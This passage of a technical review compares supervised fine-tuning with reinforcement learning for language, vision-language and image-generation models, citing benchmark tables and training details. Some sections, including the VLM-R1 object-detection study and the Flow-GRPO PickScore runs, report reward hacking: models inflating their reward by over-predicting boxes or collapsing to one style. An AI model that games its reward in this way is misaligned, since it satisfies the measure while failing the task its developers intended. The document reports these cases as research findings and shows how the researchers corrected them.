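| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both errors | 48.3 |
| Averaging corrected | 49.1 |
| Optimizer corrected | 53.4 |
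| Both corrected | 54.0 |
| verl, a separate program | 53.8 |

The close match with verl is good evidence that the corrections were complete. Neither error explains SRFT's weak SFT baseline, which used a learning rate ten times lower and batches twice as large. With those settings, Limozin and colleagues also got 48.3. Better settings raised the score to 53.8, reducing SRFT's lead over SFT on these benchmarks from 7.6 points to 2.1.

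The main comparison used six mathematics benchmarks and three tests of science and general knowledge. For LUFFY and ReLIFT, the table lists the published score, then the score from a new run.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Corrected SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| Corrected SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 |
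| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 / 46.3 | 57.8 / 58.0 |
| ReLIFT | – / 48.8 | 59.5 / 56.2 |

In mathematics, SFT followed by RL beat the best mixed method by 3.8 points, and corrected SFT alone beat three of the five mixed methods. On other subjects, the mixed method SRFT led SFT followed by RL by 2.6 points. More than two thirds of that lead came from GPQA Diamond, where SRFT scored 46.4% and SFT followed by RL scored 40.6%. SFT alone scored only 24.6% there, about what guessing among four options would give, so adding RL closed much of the gap with SRFT.

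The 500-step version also used more compute than LUFFY or ReLIFT. Limozin and colleagues estimate that the 50-step version took 3.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, LUFFY 6.7 × 10¹⁹ and ReLIFT 8.8 × 10¹⁹. By the same formula, the 500-step version would take roughly 14 × 10¹⁹. The 50-step version is therefore the fairer comparison, and it still beat every mixed method in mathematics.

The difference was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which had seen less mathematics in pretraining. On five benchmarks, SFT alone averaged 33.9 and SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7, while the best mixed method, HPT, averaged 21.5. After SFT, the Llama model began RL with a reward of about 60%, whereas with LUFFY and ReLIFT its reward began near zero and never exceeded 30% in 500 steps. This is an example of the exploration problem, because the model learned too slowly from a few expert solutions among many failed rollouts.

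Some of the comparisons are less direct than others because Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers. Those papers had used a simpler prompt format for Llama. Limozin and colleagues could not confirm the SFT settings behind ReLIFT and HPT. They also did not test RL without SFT, or a mixed method that starts from a properly trained SFT model. Such a mixed method might still do better than ordinary RL.

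The optimizer error weakened the SFT baselines but not the mixed methods, whose software did not use DeepSpeed. The error occurs only when the optimizer is kept in main memory and each batch is split into parts. There is no basis for assuming that other studies using DeepSpeed, or programs built on it, have faulty SFT results unless their settings are known.

### When a better SFT score leads to a worse result

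Developers often start RL from the SFT model with the highest score. Kang and colleagues tested this practice by training hundreds of models, using more than a million GPU-hours. They varied the SFT data and the number of passes over it, then applied GRPO and measured the results on seven mathematics benchmarks.

More passes over the SFT data often improved the model after SFT but not after RL. With Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, scores after SFT kept rising for up to four passes over the same data, but scores after RL stopped improving after two. With Qwen3-4B-Base, most SFT runs raised the score before RL but led to a lower score after RL than running RL directly on the base model. For the same SFT compute, though, two passes over half the examples usually gave a better final model than one pass over all of them.

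SFT scores were also misleading for models trained on short examples. These examples resembled what the models already wrote, so scores rose quickly, but the models then gained less from RL than those trained on examples of varied length. With Qwen3-4B-Base, a mixture of the 10,000 longest and 10,000 shortest examples gave the best final result.

Two other measurements predicted the outcome of RL better than accuracy after SFT. One is the loss on held-out examples, solutions from the same source that the model has not trained on. This loss can rise with repeated training even while accuracy improves, a sign that the model is fitting its particular examples too closely. The other is pass@64, because RL can turn occasional successes into frequent ones. The table shows how well each measurement ranked the SFT models by their performance after RL, where 1 means a perfect ranking:

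| What varied in SFT | Model | Accuracy after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is not comparable between datasets, so it can't help developers choose examples. Accuracy after SFT was useful, but it was least reliable for choosing data, where developers might most want to use it. Each ranking covers only 10 to 17 SFT models, and all the rankings concern mathematics and GRPO.

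Pass@k may also fail as a predictor when the SFT loss changes, as in the earlier comparison of SFT and DFT on Qwen3-8B-Base. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes several newer losses designed to prepare a model for RL. Some put more weight on uncertain tokens, while others raise the probability of the example's token but preserve the relative probabilities of the alternatives. Both kinds are meant to teach the model the solution without making it repeat that solution every time.

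### Choosing varied solutions

The examples can also preserve variety. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) compared two equally large sets of correct solutions from the same pool, one with varied reasoning and one with similar reasoning. They selected the sets using a program that labeled the steps in each solution, such as splitting a problem into cases or checking a result, and recorded the steps' frequency and order. The later RL was the same for both sets.

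OLMo3-7B did better after RL on logic puzzles if its SFT had used the varied set. Its pass@8 was 16.9 points higher on puzzle types that were included in RL but not in SFT. Across the whole test, it solved 1,133 questions that the other model missed and missed 53 that the other solved. These figures come from one run with each set. Varied solutions also helped when a single model had written all of them, raising Qwen3-4B-Base's average pass@8 across ten mathematics benchmarks by 3.4 to 6.2 points.

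Zhang and colleagues suggest that SFT on varied solutions gives RL more groups with both successes and failures. Before RL, the model trained on varied solutions had mixed results on 54.7% of 64 mathematics prompts, compared with 46.9% for the model trained on similar solutions, although the first model's average accuracy was slightly lower. This fits their explanation, but the difference is only five prompts.

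A deliberately uniform dataset is also a weak baseline, since few developers would choose one. The method's relative gains in average score were smaller, from 1.2% to 10.8%, against random selection and four other selection methods on three public collections of solutions. However, the method takes little compute. It doesn't need a model to read the solutions, and it processed about 2.1 million of them in three hours on one machine without a GPU.

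### Dividing a budget between the stages

Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of each method to use in biology in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*. They connected language models to existing models of DNA, RNA and proteins, then trained them with SFT and GRPO. In the DNA task, the model predicted how a genetic variant leads to disease through a chain of molecular interactions, and the OOD test used interaction networks that were absent from training. In the RNA task, the model chose the most promising drug target for a disease, and the OOD test used a disease that was not in the training data.

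Longer SFT again improved accuracy on the training task but eventually reduced it on changed tasks. With Qwen3-1.7B on DNA, accuracy on familiar networks rose from about 68% after one pass to 90% after 16. On new networks, it peaked at about 73% after two to four passes and fell to 68% after 32. Starting RL from a strong SFT checkpoint raised OOD accuracy on this task by about five points, mostly in the first few passes.

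The researchers then fixed the total at eight passes over the data and varied the split between SFT and RL. One to three passes of SFT, with RL for the rest, generally gave the best OOD results on both tasks. On DNA, accuracy on new networks peaked at about 78%. SFT alone gave about 71% with Qwen3-1.7B and 68% with Gemma 4 E2B, and RL alone also did worse than the mixed schedules.

Although the schedules had equal numbers of passes, those with more RL used much more compute. One pass of RL with eight rollouts per prompt takes about 11 times as much compute as one pass of SFT on answers of the same length, according to the formula that Limozin and colleagues used. Fesser and colleagues acknowledge this difference and do not claim to have found the best division of compute. The failure of RL alone is harder to attribute to differences in compute, because that schedule used the most.

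The two stages also differed in how many parameters they needed to train. Both used LoRA, whose rank determines how many parameters it adds to the model. On the RNA task, SFT worked best with a rank of 64 or 256, while RL gained little from ranks above 16 and sometimes did worse with them on the unseen disease.

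## Imitated and rewarded reasoning in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images. An encoder converts each image into visual tokens, which a language model processes together with the question. After DeepSeek-R1 appeared in early 2025, many developers tried to teach these models similar written reasoning, usually with SFT on example solutions and then RL. That order generally works well in text models, but Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) found in *SFT or RL?* that in vision-language models, SFT could do harm that RL did not repair.

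### A teacher that never saw the images

DeepSeek-R1 could not read images, so Chen, Tu and colleagues gave it descriptions. They built most of their examples in four steps:

1. A GPT-4 model wrote a detailed caption for each image, sometimes with help from the source dataset, such as the recipe for a computer-generated scene.
2. DeepSeek-R1 read the caption and the question, then wrote a chain of thought and an answer. Its prompt told it to write as if it were looking at the picture.
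3. Another language model replaced any remaining mention of a "caption" or "description" with "the image".
4. A third model compared the final answer with the known one, and the researchers discarded the failures.

During SFT, the student receives the real image and learns to reproduce R1's text. If that text states something visible, the student can lower its loss by learning to read the fact from the picture. It can also lower the loss by learning R1's phrasing, which it can reproduce without using the image. For example, one question was how many objects would remain in a scene without its balls, and R1 wrote that it should "make sure there are no other balls mentioned". That check makes sense when working from a caption, but the student can copy the sentence without checking the picture.

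The researchers then treated phrases of self-correction, such as "wait" or "hmm", as a sign of a difficult question and reserved examples containing them for RL. This gave 126,413 examples for SFT and 25,195 for RL. The division was crude because the program searched for strings of letters rather than whole words, so "against" counted as "again".

### Scores after SFT and after RL

Chen, Tu and colleagues tested the models on six benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions, got much worse after SFT:

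| SFT data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8 |
| 25,000 examples | 21.6 |
| 55,000 examples with self-correction | 21.3 |
| All 126,000 examples | 12.7 |

The model's score fell by 10.2 points after fine-tuning on the 25,000 examples and by 19.1 points after fine-tuning on the full set. The paper prints these losses as percentages, but relative to the starting score they are 32% and 60%. Larger models also did worse, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B losing about half its score after fine-tuning on the full set.

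For RL, the researchers used GRPO with a reward that covered both perception and reasoning. A program checked counts, multiple-choice answers and mathematical expressions. When the task was to locate an object, the reward was the intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two equal boxes that overlap by half have an IoU of 1/3. Open-ended questions used a reward model, S, which compared the answer y with a reference answer y\*:

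r(y) = 1 − exp(−k · (S(y) − S(y\*))) if S(y) > S(y\*), and 0 otherwise

The constant k sets how quickly the reward rises towards 1. An open-ended answer received a reward of 0 unless it beat the reference. Answers that the program could not extract also received 0, which taught the model to use the required format.

In only 49 steps, RL without SFT raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 31.8 to 35.4 and the 7B version's from 40.1 to 42.5. The older Qwen2-VL-2B did not improve. On three of the benchmarks, using only programmed checks as the reward raised the 3B model's average from 25.3 to 29.1, and adding the open-ended reward raised it to 31.5.

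The researchers also ran SFT on 25,000 examples before RL, using two versions of Qwen2-VL-7B:

| Starting model | RL only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 32.5 | 19.8 |
| Base | 30.7 | 25.7 |

The instruction-tuned model had scored 28.8 before any training, so SFT followed by RL lowered its score by nine points. In a similar test with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model trained on 10,000 SFT examples began RL with a reward of about 0.20, compared with 0.05 without SFT. RL raised its reward only to about 0.35, while the model without SFT reached about 0.5. The SFT model's higher starting reward probably came from learning the answer format.

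### Was it "pseudo reasoning"?

Chen, Tu and colleagues attribute the losses to what they call pseudo reasoning paths. In their view, the student imitates the look of expert reasoning, including its hesitation and self-correction, and this habit limits what it explores during RL. Their results give little support to the idea that imitated self-correction is especially harmful, since the 55,000 examples that contained it did about as much damage as 25,000 that did not.

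A limit on answer length may account for part of the loss. In the tests, models could write at most 800 tokens, and an answer that reached the limit before its conclusion would count as wrong. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, allowed 24,000 tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 34,000 examples with long reasoning, which made its answers more than ten times as long. Their averages over five benchmarks were:

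| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.3 |
| SFT | 51.4 |
| RL | 55.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 51.4 |
| SFT and RL in alternation | 53.6 |
| Gradual change from SFT to RL | 54.9 |

SFT no longer caused a collapse, but RL alone was still better, and RL after SFT added nothing. Shortening the SFT stage to one pass did not help. SFT made the model worse at questions it had usually solved before and better at those it had rarely solved. On the rarely solved questions, SFT sometimes did better than RL, so the model's reasoning there was more than an imitation of style. The examples also came from a different teacher, so the longer limit may not be the only reason for the better result.

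The frozen vision encoder is an unlikely cause. Both groups froze it during SFT, and Chen, Yu and colleagues found that this worked at least as well as training it. Freezing the encoder might still hide other differences between SFT and RL. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) reports that post-training changes a model's visual representations, and that RL, which the paper defines to include DPO, produces stronger ones than SFT.

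The choice of examples is a more serious problem. The 25,000 SFT examples were the ones with the highest perplexity, meaning that two small Qwen models assigned their text the lowest probability. SFT changes a model most when training on such text. The smaller sets of 5,000 and 10,000 came from the top of the same ranking, so every test of SFT before RL used unusually improbable examples. Training on the full set, which also contained more probable text, did even more damage, but it took five times as many steps.

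Those steps amounted to a single pass over the data. In text models, SFT on long reasoning can lower scores at first and raise them after several passes, so Chen, Tu and colleagues may have stopped too early. Their scores fell further with more steps, but those steps used new examples instead of repeating old ones, so the result does not show whether more passes would have helped.

The two datasets also differed in subject. Mathematics and counting made up about 60% of the RL examples but only 20% of the SFT examples, while most of the benchmarks test mathematics. This difference favors RL in a direct comparison with SFT, but it cannot explain why SFT before RL was harmful, since both arms of that experiment used the same RL data.

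### Captions and teachers that can see

Errors in the captions may have mattered too. The researchers excluded one geometry dataset from SFT because its captions kept describing things that were not there. For the other datasets, they checked only the final answer, which can be right even when the caption is wrong.

*OpenMMReasoner* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a teacher model that takes images as input, Qwen3-VL-235B. SFT on about 59,000 of the teacher's verified solutions raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on three benchmarks from 45.3 to 50.5. Using eight solutions per question raised it to 55.2, and adding more mathematics data raised it to 56.3. The same 7B model lost half its score in the earlier experiment, so SFT on visual reasoning does not have to be harmful.

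The later RL also helped, but its effect depended heavily on the algorithm. GSPO, a relative of GRPO that clips the probability of the whole answer instead of each token, raised the model's average on a wider set of nine benchmarks from 49.4 to 54.3. DAPO with eight rollouts per prompt lowered it to 45.6. Zhang and colleagues did not run RL without SFT, so their results don't show whether SFT made the final model better than RL alone would have.

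A teacher that works from captions can also be useful. In *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision*, Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe each image and a text-only model reason from the description. A third model then inserted phrases such as "check the image again" into the reasoning. After SFT and RL, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained an average of 7 points on seven benchmarks. However, both training stages also directly encouraged attention to the image, so the gain cannot be attributed to the reasoning examples alone.

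Some evidence favors leaving images out of the SFT stage. In Chen, Yu and colleagues' experiments, training on 1,000 text-only solutions by DeepSeek-R1 raised the average to 52.5, higher than training on the 34,000 examples with images did. Solutions by a Gemini model to the same 1,000 questions lowered the average to 48.7, so the quality of the reasoning mattered.

Luo and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on others. They measured the ratio of attention on visual tokens to attention on the system prompt, the general instructions before the question. Across ten models, this ratio correlated with reasoning scores at 0.96. Models that began with text-only reasoning had high ratios, while one trained on reasoning about images had almost the same ratio as its starting model. Increasing attention to the image without training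 raised scores by only one or two points, so attention is probably a small part of the cause. The ten models also came from different developers and were trained on different data.

### Finding objects in a picture

For some visual tasks, a reward is easy to compute and no written reasoning is needed as an example. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-R1*, compared SFT and GRPO on two of them with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In the referring task, the model draws a box around one described object. The training descriptions mention position or appearance, such as a person's place in the picture. The harder test, LISA-Grounding, requires more inference, for example recognizing which player is the goalkeeper. After 600 steps, accuracy was:

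| Test | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO (like the training data) | 88.7% | 88.7% | 90.6% |
| RefCOCO+ (like the training data) | 82.0% | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| LISA-Grounding (harder descriptions) | 56.5% | 54.8% | 63.1% |

RL improved the model on both kinds of test. SFT hardly changed it, even on familiar descriptions, perhaps because both methods used the same low learning rate. SFT often needs a higher rate, so this comparison may underestimate SFT.

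In the detection task, the model receives a list of object names and must draw a box around every example it finds. Shen and colleagues first used mean average precision (mAP) as the reward, a standard score that measures how well the predicted boxes match the true ones, averaged over categories. The usual software leaves out categories that do not appear in the image, so false boxes in those categories do not lower the reward. The model learned to list far too many objects. Its reward was high, but its score fell from 14.2 to 11.8 on a test that counted all 80 categories.

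The researchers corrected this reward hacking with a penalty for extra boxes:

reward = mAP · min(1, true number of boxes / predicted number of boxes)

If an image contains 3 objects and the model draws 12 boxes, the reward is a quarter of the mAP. With this change, the model scored 21.1, compared with 18.5 for SFT. This one factor in the reward determined whether RL did clearly worse or clearly better than SFT. The penalty may also make a model more cautious. Across three model sizes, RL improved precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) more than recall (the share of true objects found).

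RL also needed suitable training images and descriptions. When Shen and colleagues trained on COCO, whose labels are mostly single words such as "person", the score fell to 12.6, even though the test images came from COCO. The successful run used a dataset with full-sentence descriptions.

### The effect of hard examples

Lu and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to the difficulty of the examples it learns from rather than to reasoning style. In their tests on changed images, SFT transferred better when its training data excluded questions the model always got wrong.

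To isolate the effect of difficulty, they sampled eight answers to each question and divided the training data into three equal sets. Easy questions had eight correct answers, hard ones had none, and medium ones had a mixture. They then trained a separate model on each set for 100 steps. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy at naming objects was:

| Training set | Ordinary photographs | Artistic renditions | Unusually difficult photographs |
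|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 57.3% | 41.1% |
| Easy | 79.2% | 59.4% | 42.2% |
| Medium | 85.5% | 58.7% | 42.5% |
| Hard | 85.3% | 43.3% | 34.9% |

Models learned the original task equally well from medium and hard examples, but only the hard ones damaged transfer. The hard examples also produced larger gradients throughout training, so a few of them could dominate the updates. The damage was much smaller when the task was to locate objects, where the 7B model trained on hard examples lost about one point on one changed test and gained slightly on the other.

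Filtering lowered performance on the original task. With all the data, ordinary SFT reached 93.7% on ordinary photographs and filtered SFT 91.4%. However, filtered SFT was 4.9 times as fast as GRPO on object naming and 3.2 times as fast on object location, including the time to sample and sort the answers.

Lu and colleagues also tested filtering on school science and mathematics problems with images, using solutions by a larger model. On six benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 55.3% after SFT on only the medium-difficulty questions, 53.9% after ordinary SFT and 53.1% after RL with GRPO. SFT used the larger model's solutions, which GRPO did not have, so these results do not show that difficulty alone explains the difference between the two methods.

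This work suggests that the choice of high-perplexity examples in *SFT or RL?* was particularly unfortunate. But perplexity differs from this work's measure of difficulty, because a model can assign low probability to a solution's wording and still answer the question correctly.

Filtering can also lower scores. Zhang and colleagues found that filtering SFT data by difficulty lowered their average score from 55.2 to 51.3, which they attribute to a loss of variety. In RL, Chen, Yu and colleagues removed the questions that the model always got right, and the average score fell from 55.1 to 52.8. Such questions give GRPO no reward signal, but the KL penalty still applies to them and helps preserve the model's existing answers.

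### Newer models and mixed results

SFT can weaken a capable vision-language model, but experiments from 2026 do not support a general rule against using it before RL. In an October 2026 survey, Yu and colleagues call the benefit of SFT before RL "conditional rather than universal", citing work in which SFT helped weak base models and harmed strong ones.

SFT is most useful when the model must learn a procedure it would rarely try on its own. *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) trains a 3B model to call image tools, read their results and correct itself over several turns. On CVBench, a test of visual perception, RL alone reached 75.3%, SFT alone 77.9% and SFT followed by RL 83.8%. On a counting test, SFT followed by RL scored only three points higher than RL alone.

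The SFT examples have to match the procedure the model will use in RL. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a 7B model to write code that reproduces a chart, then to improve the code after seeing the result. With RL and no SFT, the model still learned to correct itself and ended only about 1% below the full method. After SFT on single attempts alone, it did not learn to correct itself from the same RL, because it had become poor at multi-turn conversations. Adding multi-turn examples solved the problem.

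Results are similarly mixed for larger and more recent models. *iVGR* (2026) reports that first-stage SFT had uneven effects on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B, possibly because the models forgot some general abilities. RL after SFT still gave the best average at every size. *Mage-VL* (2026) replaced SFT on images with SFT on the same number of tokens of text-only mathematics and programming examples. After RL on images, the model trained first on text had the higher average over 24 visual benchmarks, which agrees with the earlier results for text-only reasoning.

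Better benchmark scores after RL do not necessarily mean that a model's vision has improved. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared models before and after RL in three published training recipes that began with SFT. Its vision score counted questions that a model answered correctly with the image but not when a black square replaced it. A second score, for connecting vision to reasoning, required a correct answer both from the image and from a written description of it.

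| Recipe | Vision, after SFT | Vision, after RL | Connection, after SFT | Connection, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 47 | 42 | 55 | 61 |
| MMR1 | 44 | 50 | 46 | 54 |
| Revisual | 40 | 35 | 56 | 59 |

The connection score rose in all three recipes, while the vision score fell in two. A model's vision score also falls if it gets better at guessing without the image, so perception may not have got worse. Li and colleagues trace the gains mainly to the middle and late layers of the network, where RL also increased attention to the image. When they froze the late layers during RL, the connection score still rose from 21 to 27, compared with 29 in normal training, so those layers cannot explain the whole improvement.

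## Controlling specific targets in image and music generation

Prompts for images and songs combine requirements that a program can check, such as the number of objects or the spelling on a sign, with qualities that only people can judge, such as beauty or musicality. RL has brought large gains on the checkable requirements, while fine-tuning on selected examples has had its best results in improving general appeal.

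### Denoising as a series of actions

Most current image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and many other recent models learn to do this through flow matching. During training, flow matching mixes a real image x₀ with noise x₁:

x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

Here t runs from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives x_t, t and the prompt, and learns to predict the direction from the image to the noise, v = x₁ − x₀. The loss is the average squared error of this prediction. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise and moves against the predicted direction in small steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium uses 40 steps by default.

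SFT uses the same loss on chosen images, except that squared error replaces −log π(y|x). RL is harder to apply because it also needs the probability of the model's own outputs. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats each denoising step as an action. The model's input is the prompt, the time t and the current noisy image, and its action is the next, slightly cleaner image. Only the finished image receives a reward, and every step that led to it gets the same advantage, as every token in a written answer does under GRPO.

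### Why Flow-GRPO adds randomness

The usual flow-matching sampler is deterministic, so each noisy image has exactly one successor. The images in a group can differ only through their starting noise, which leaves RL little to explore. GRPO also compares the probability of each action before and after an update, and that probability takes a lot of computation to calculate for a deterministic sampler. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) describes much of the research on online RL for flow models as a search for practical solutions to this problem.

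Flow-GRPO adds a little Gaussian noise at every step. Noise alone would change what the model generates, so the method also adjusts the direction of each step to compensate. In theory, the images at every t then have the same distribution as before, although individual runs follow different paths. Each step now has a simple probability:

next image = μ(x_t) + σ · ε

log p(next image | x_t) = −‖next image − μ(x_t)‖² / (2σ²) + constant

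Here μ(x_t) is the average next image computed by the network, σ is the amount of noise, and ε is a standard Gaussian sample. Training moves μ towards the points the sampler passed through if the finished image scored above its group's average, and away from them if it scored below.

When Liu and colleagues trained the model to write text in images, too little noise slowed learning, and too much degraded the images until every reward was zero and training failed.

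They also made training more than four times as fast, without lowering the final reward, by using 10 denoising steps during training and the full 40 only for testing. The 10-step images had blurred details and drifting colors, but GRPO depends only on which images in a group are better.

*Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the added noise makes clipping less reliable. If an update shifts μ by a distance d, the KL divergence between the old and new steps is d²/(2σ²) for every sample, but the probability ratio that GRPO clips varies from sample to sample. With d = 0.2σ, the KL divergence is only 0.02, yet about 31% of samples fall outside a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 by chance. Flow-DPPO therefore uses the exact KL divergence, and blocks an update only when the divergence exceeds a limit and the update would move the model further from the old one.

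### Rewards for counts and written text

For counting, Flow-GRPO uses an object detector and this reward:

r = 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested

If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the image shows three, the reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The reward is also 0.75 for five giraffes, and it is 0.5 for two. Because the reward gives partial credit, the model can learn even when every image in a group has the wrong count. Four images with one, two, two and three giraffes get rewards of 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, which give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A pass-or-fail reward would give all four an advantage of zero.

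For text, the reward is

r = max(1 − edits / number of characters requested, 0)

where "edits" is the smallest number of single-character changes that would correct the text. A sign that reads "COFEE" instead of "COFFEE" needs one edit to six characters and earns 0.83.

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with groups of 24 images. GenEval, a benchmark that uses object detection to check whether images match their prompts, gave these scores:

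| GenEval task | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 78% | 99% |
| Counting | 50% | 95% |
| Colors | 81% | 92% |
| Position | 24% | 99% |
| Matching colors to objects | 52% | 86% |
| Overall | 63% | 95% |

The overall score also includes prompts for a single object, which the model already handled well. In a separate run on text rendering, accuracy rose from 59% to 92%.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 84% on GenEval, but the benchmark favors Flow-GRPO in this comparison. Flow-GRPO's training prompts came from GenEval's templates, and its reward used GenEval's detection software. The researchers removed test prompts from the training set, but the model was still trained for this particular test.

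Other tests suggest that the model's improvement generalizes beyond its training prompts. After training on 60 types of object, its GenEval score on 20 unseen types rose from 64% to 90%. After training on prompts for two to four objects, its accuracy with five or six rose from 13% to 48%. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relationships, its score for object counts rose from 0.593 to 0.675 and its score for two-dimensional positions from 0.285 to 0.545. Its texture score fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724.

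Recent work uses GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 12.4 on it before RL. When Ping and colleagues trained the model on GenEval2-style prompts with several rewards, it reached 39.9 with Flow-GRPO and 51.6 with the best version of Flow-DPPO. FLUX2-klein-base-9B, a newer model, rose from 25.4 to 57.7 with Flow-DPPO.

### What the KL penalty preserved

A model can draw the right number of giraffes and still produce ugly pictures, since the reward measures only the count. To check for this, Liu and colleagues tested their models on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts outside the training data. DeQA measures distortion and other technical flaws, and ImageReward predicts human preference. Higher scores are better on both.

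| Training reward | KL penalty | Result on trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text | No | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text | Yes | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With the GenEval and text rewards, the KL penalty preserved image quality and barely weakened the trained skill. Training took longer with the penalty, but the model still reached nearly the same reward as without it, so the penalty did more than stop training early.

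Training with PickScore, a reward model trained on human choices between images, caused a different problem. Without the penalty, quality scores stayed high, but the model settled on one style and drew nearly the same picture from different starting noise. The penalty kept the pictures varied, although the researchers supported this with example images and did not measure variety with a score. They still saw occasional reward hacking on some prompts with the penalty.

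When Ping and colleagues trained only on GenEval2, preference scores on unrelated prompts rose at first but fell as training continued. They fell less with Flow-DPPO, which in most settings also kept the model closer to the original in KL divergence. Language models show a similar link between KL divergence and forgetting.

### SFT, reward weighting and DPO with the same reward

An appendix to *Flow-GRPO* compares RL with three other ways to use the same reward. Each method generated groups of 24 images and then updated the model differently:

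- SFT trained on the image with the highest reward.
- Reward-weighted regression trained on all the images, with larger weights for higher rewards.
- DPO used the best image as the preferred output and the worst as the rejected one.

The offline versions always used images from the original model, while the online versions updated the model that generated the images every 40 training steps.

Flow-GRPO did best by a wide margin on GenEval and PickScore. Online DPO came second, ahead of offline DPO, but it could collapse if its penalty strength β was too small. SFT and offline DPO improved with training, but reward-weighted regression did not. The results appear only as training curves.

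This is the most closely matched comparison of SFT and RL for image generation among these studies, because both methods used the same reward and group size. It favors RL but does not isolate one cause. SFT discarded 23 of every 24 images, while GRPO learned from both good and bad ones. GRPO also trained on fresh images, while online SFT could use images from a model up to 40 steps old.

### Fine-tuning on a few selected images

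The case for fine-tuning depends on careful selection of examples, as it did with LIMA's thousand text examples. Meta pretrained Emu (2023), an influential early example for images, on 1.1 billion captioned images, then fine-tuned it on a few thousand exceptionally attractive ones. People preferred its images to those of the pretrained model in 82.9% of comparisons. On a public set of prompts, they preferred its images for visual appeal over those of SDXL, a leading open model at the time, in 68.4% of comparisons. These results show the value of good examples, but neither comparison involved RL.

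Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, replaced hand-picked images with ones the model had generated itself. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites each of 10,000 prompts in more detail, in several versions.
2. The image model draws pictures for the original and rewritten prompts, about 50,000 in all.
3. Three scorers, HPSv2.1, PickScore and the Aesthetic Score (AES), rate every picture against the original prompt. The filter keeps a prompt's pictures only if at least one rewritten version beats the original on all three scores.
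4. The model trains on the 100 pictures with the highest combined score, each weighted by its advantage over others for the same prompt.

The model is trained on the original prompt rather than the rewritten one, so it learns to respond to a short prompt with the image it would have generated from a detailed one.

On prompts from HPDv2, a human-preference dataset, SDXL gave these average scores:

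| Method | HPSv2.1 (in filter) | AES (in filter) | ImageReward (held out) | MPS (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.93 | 5.803 | 0.819 | 14.35 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 29.76 | 5.851 | 1.037 | 14.70 |
| SmPO | 31.40 | 5.950 | 1.081 | 14.89 |
| SPO | 32.32 | 6.015 | 1.103 | 15.36 |
| CRAFT | 32.67 | 6.031 | 1.312 | 15.62 |

The other three methods are forms of preference optimization related to DPO. CRAFT's lead on HPSv2.1 and AES is weak evidence because CRAFT used the same scorers to select its training images. Sun and colleagues left PickScore out of the evaluation because most of the competing methods had trained on closely related data, but they kept the two scorers that favor their own method. CRAFT also led on ImageReward and MPS, which its filter did not use, and in a small study with human judges. ImageReward and MPS also predict human preference, so they may share some biases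 with the scorers in the filter.

On a second set of prompts, from Pick-a-Pic, SDXL's ImageReward score was 0.649 before training, 1.110 after SFT on the same 100 images without advantage weights, and 1.308 after CRAFT. Plain SFT on the selected images thus gave about 70% of CRAFT's improvement, and weighting them gave the rest.

The method takes more compute than the number of selected images suggests. Fine-tuning SDXL took 4 GPU-hours, but generating and scoring the candidates took another 20. The total of 24 is still well below the 63 GPU-hours for SPO and 638 for Diffusion-DPO.

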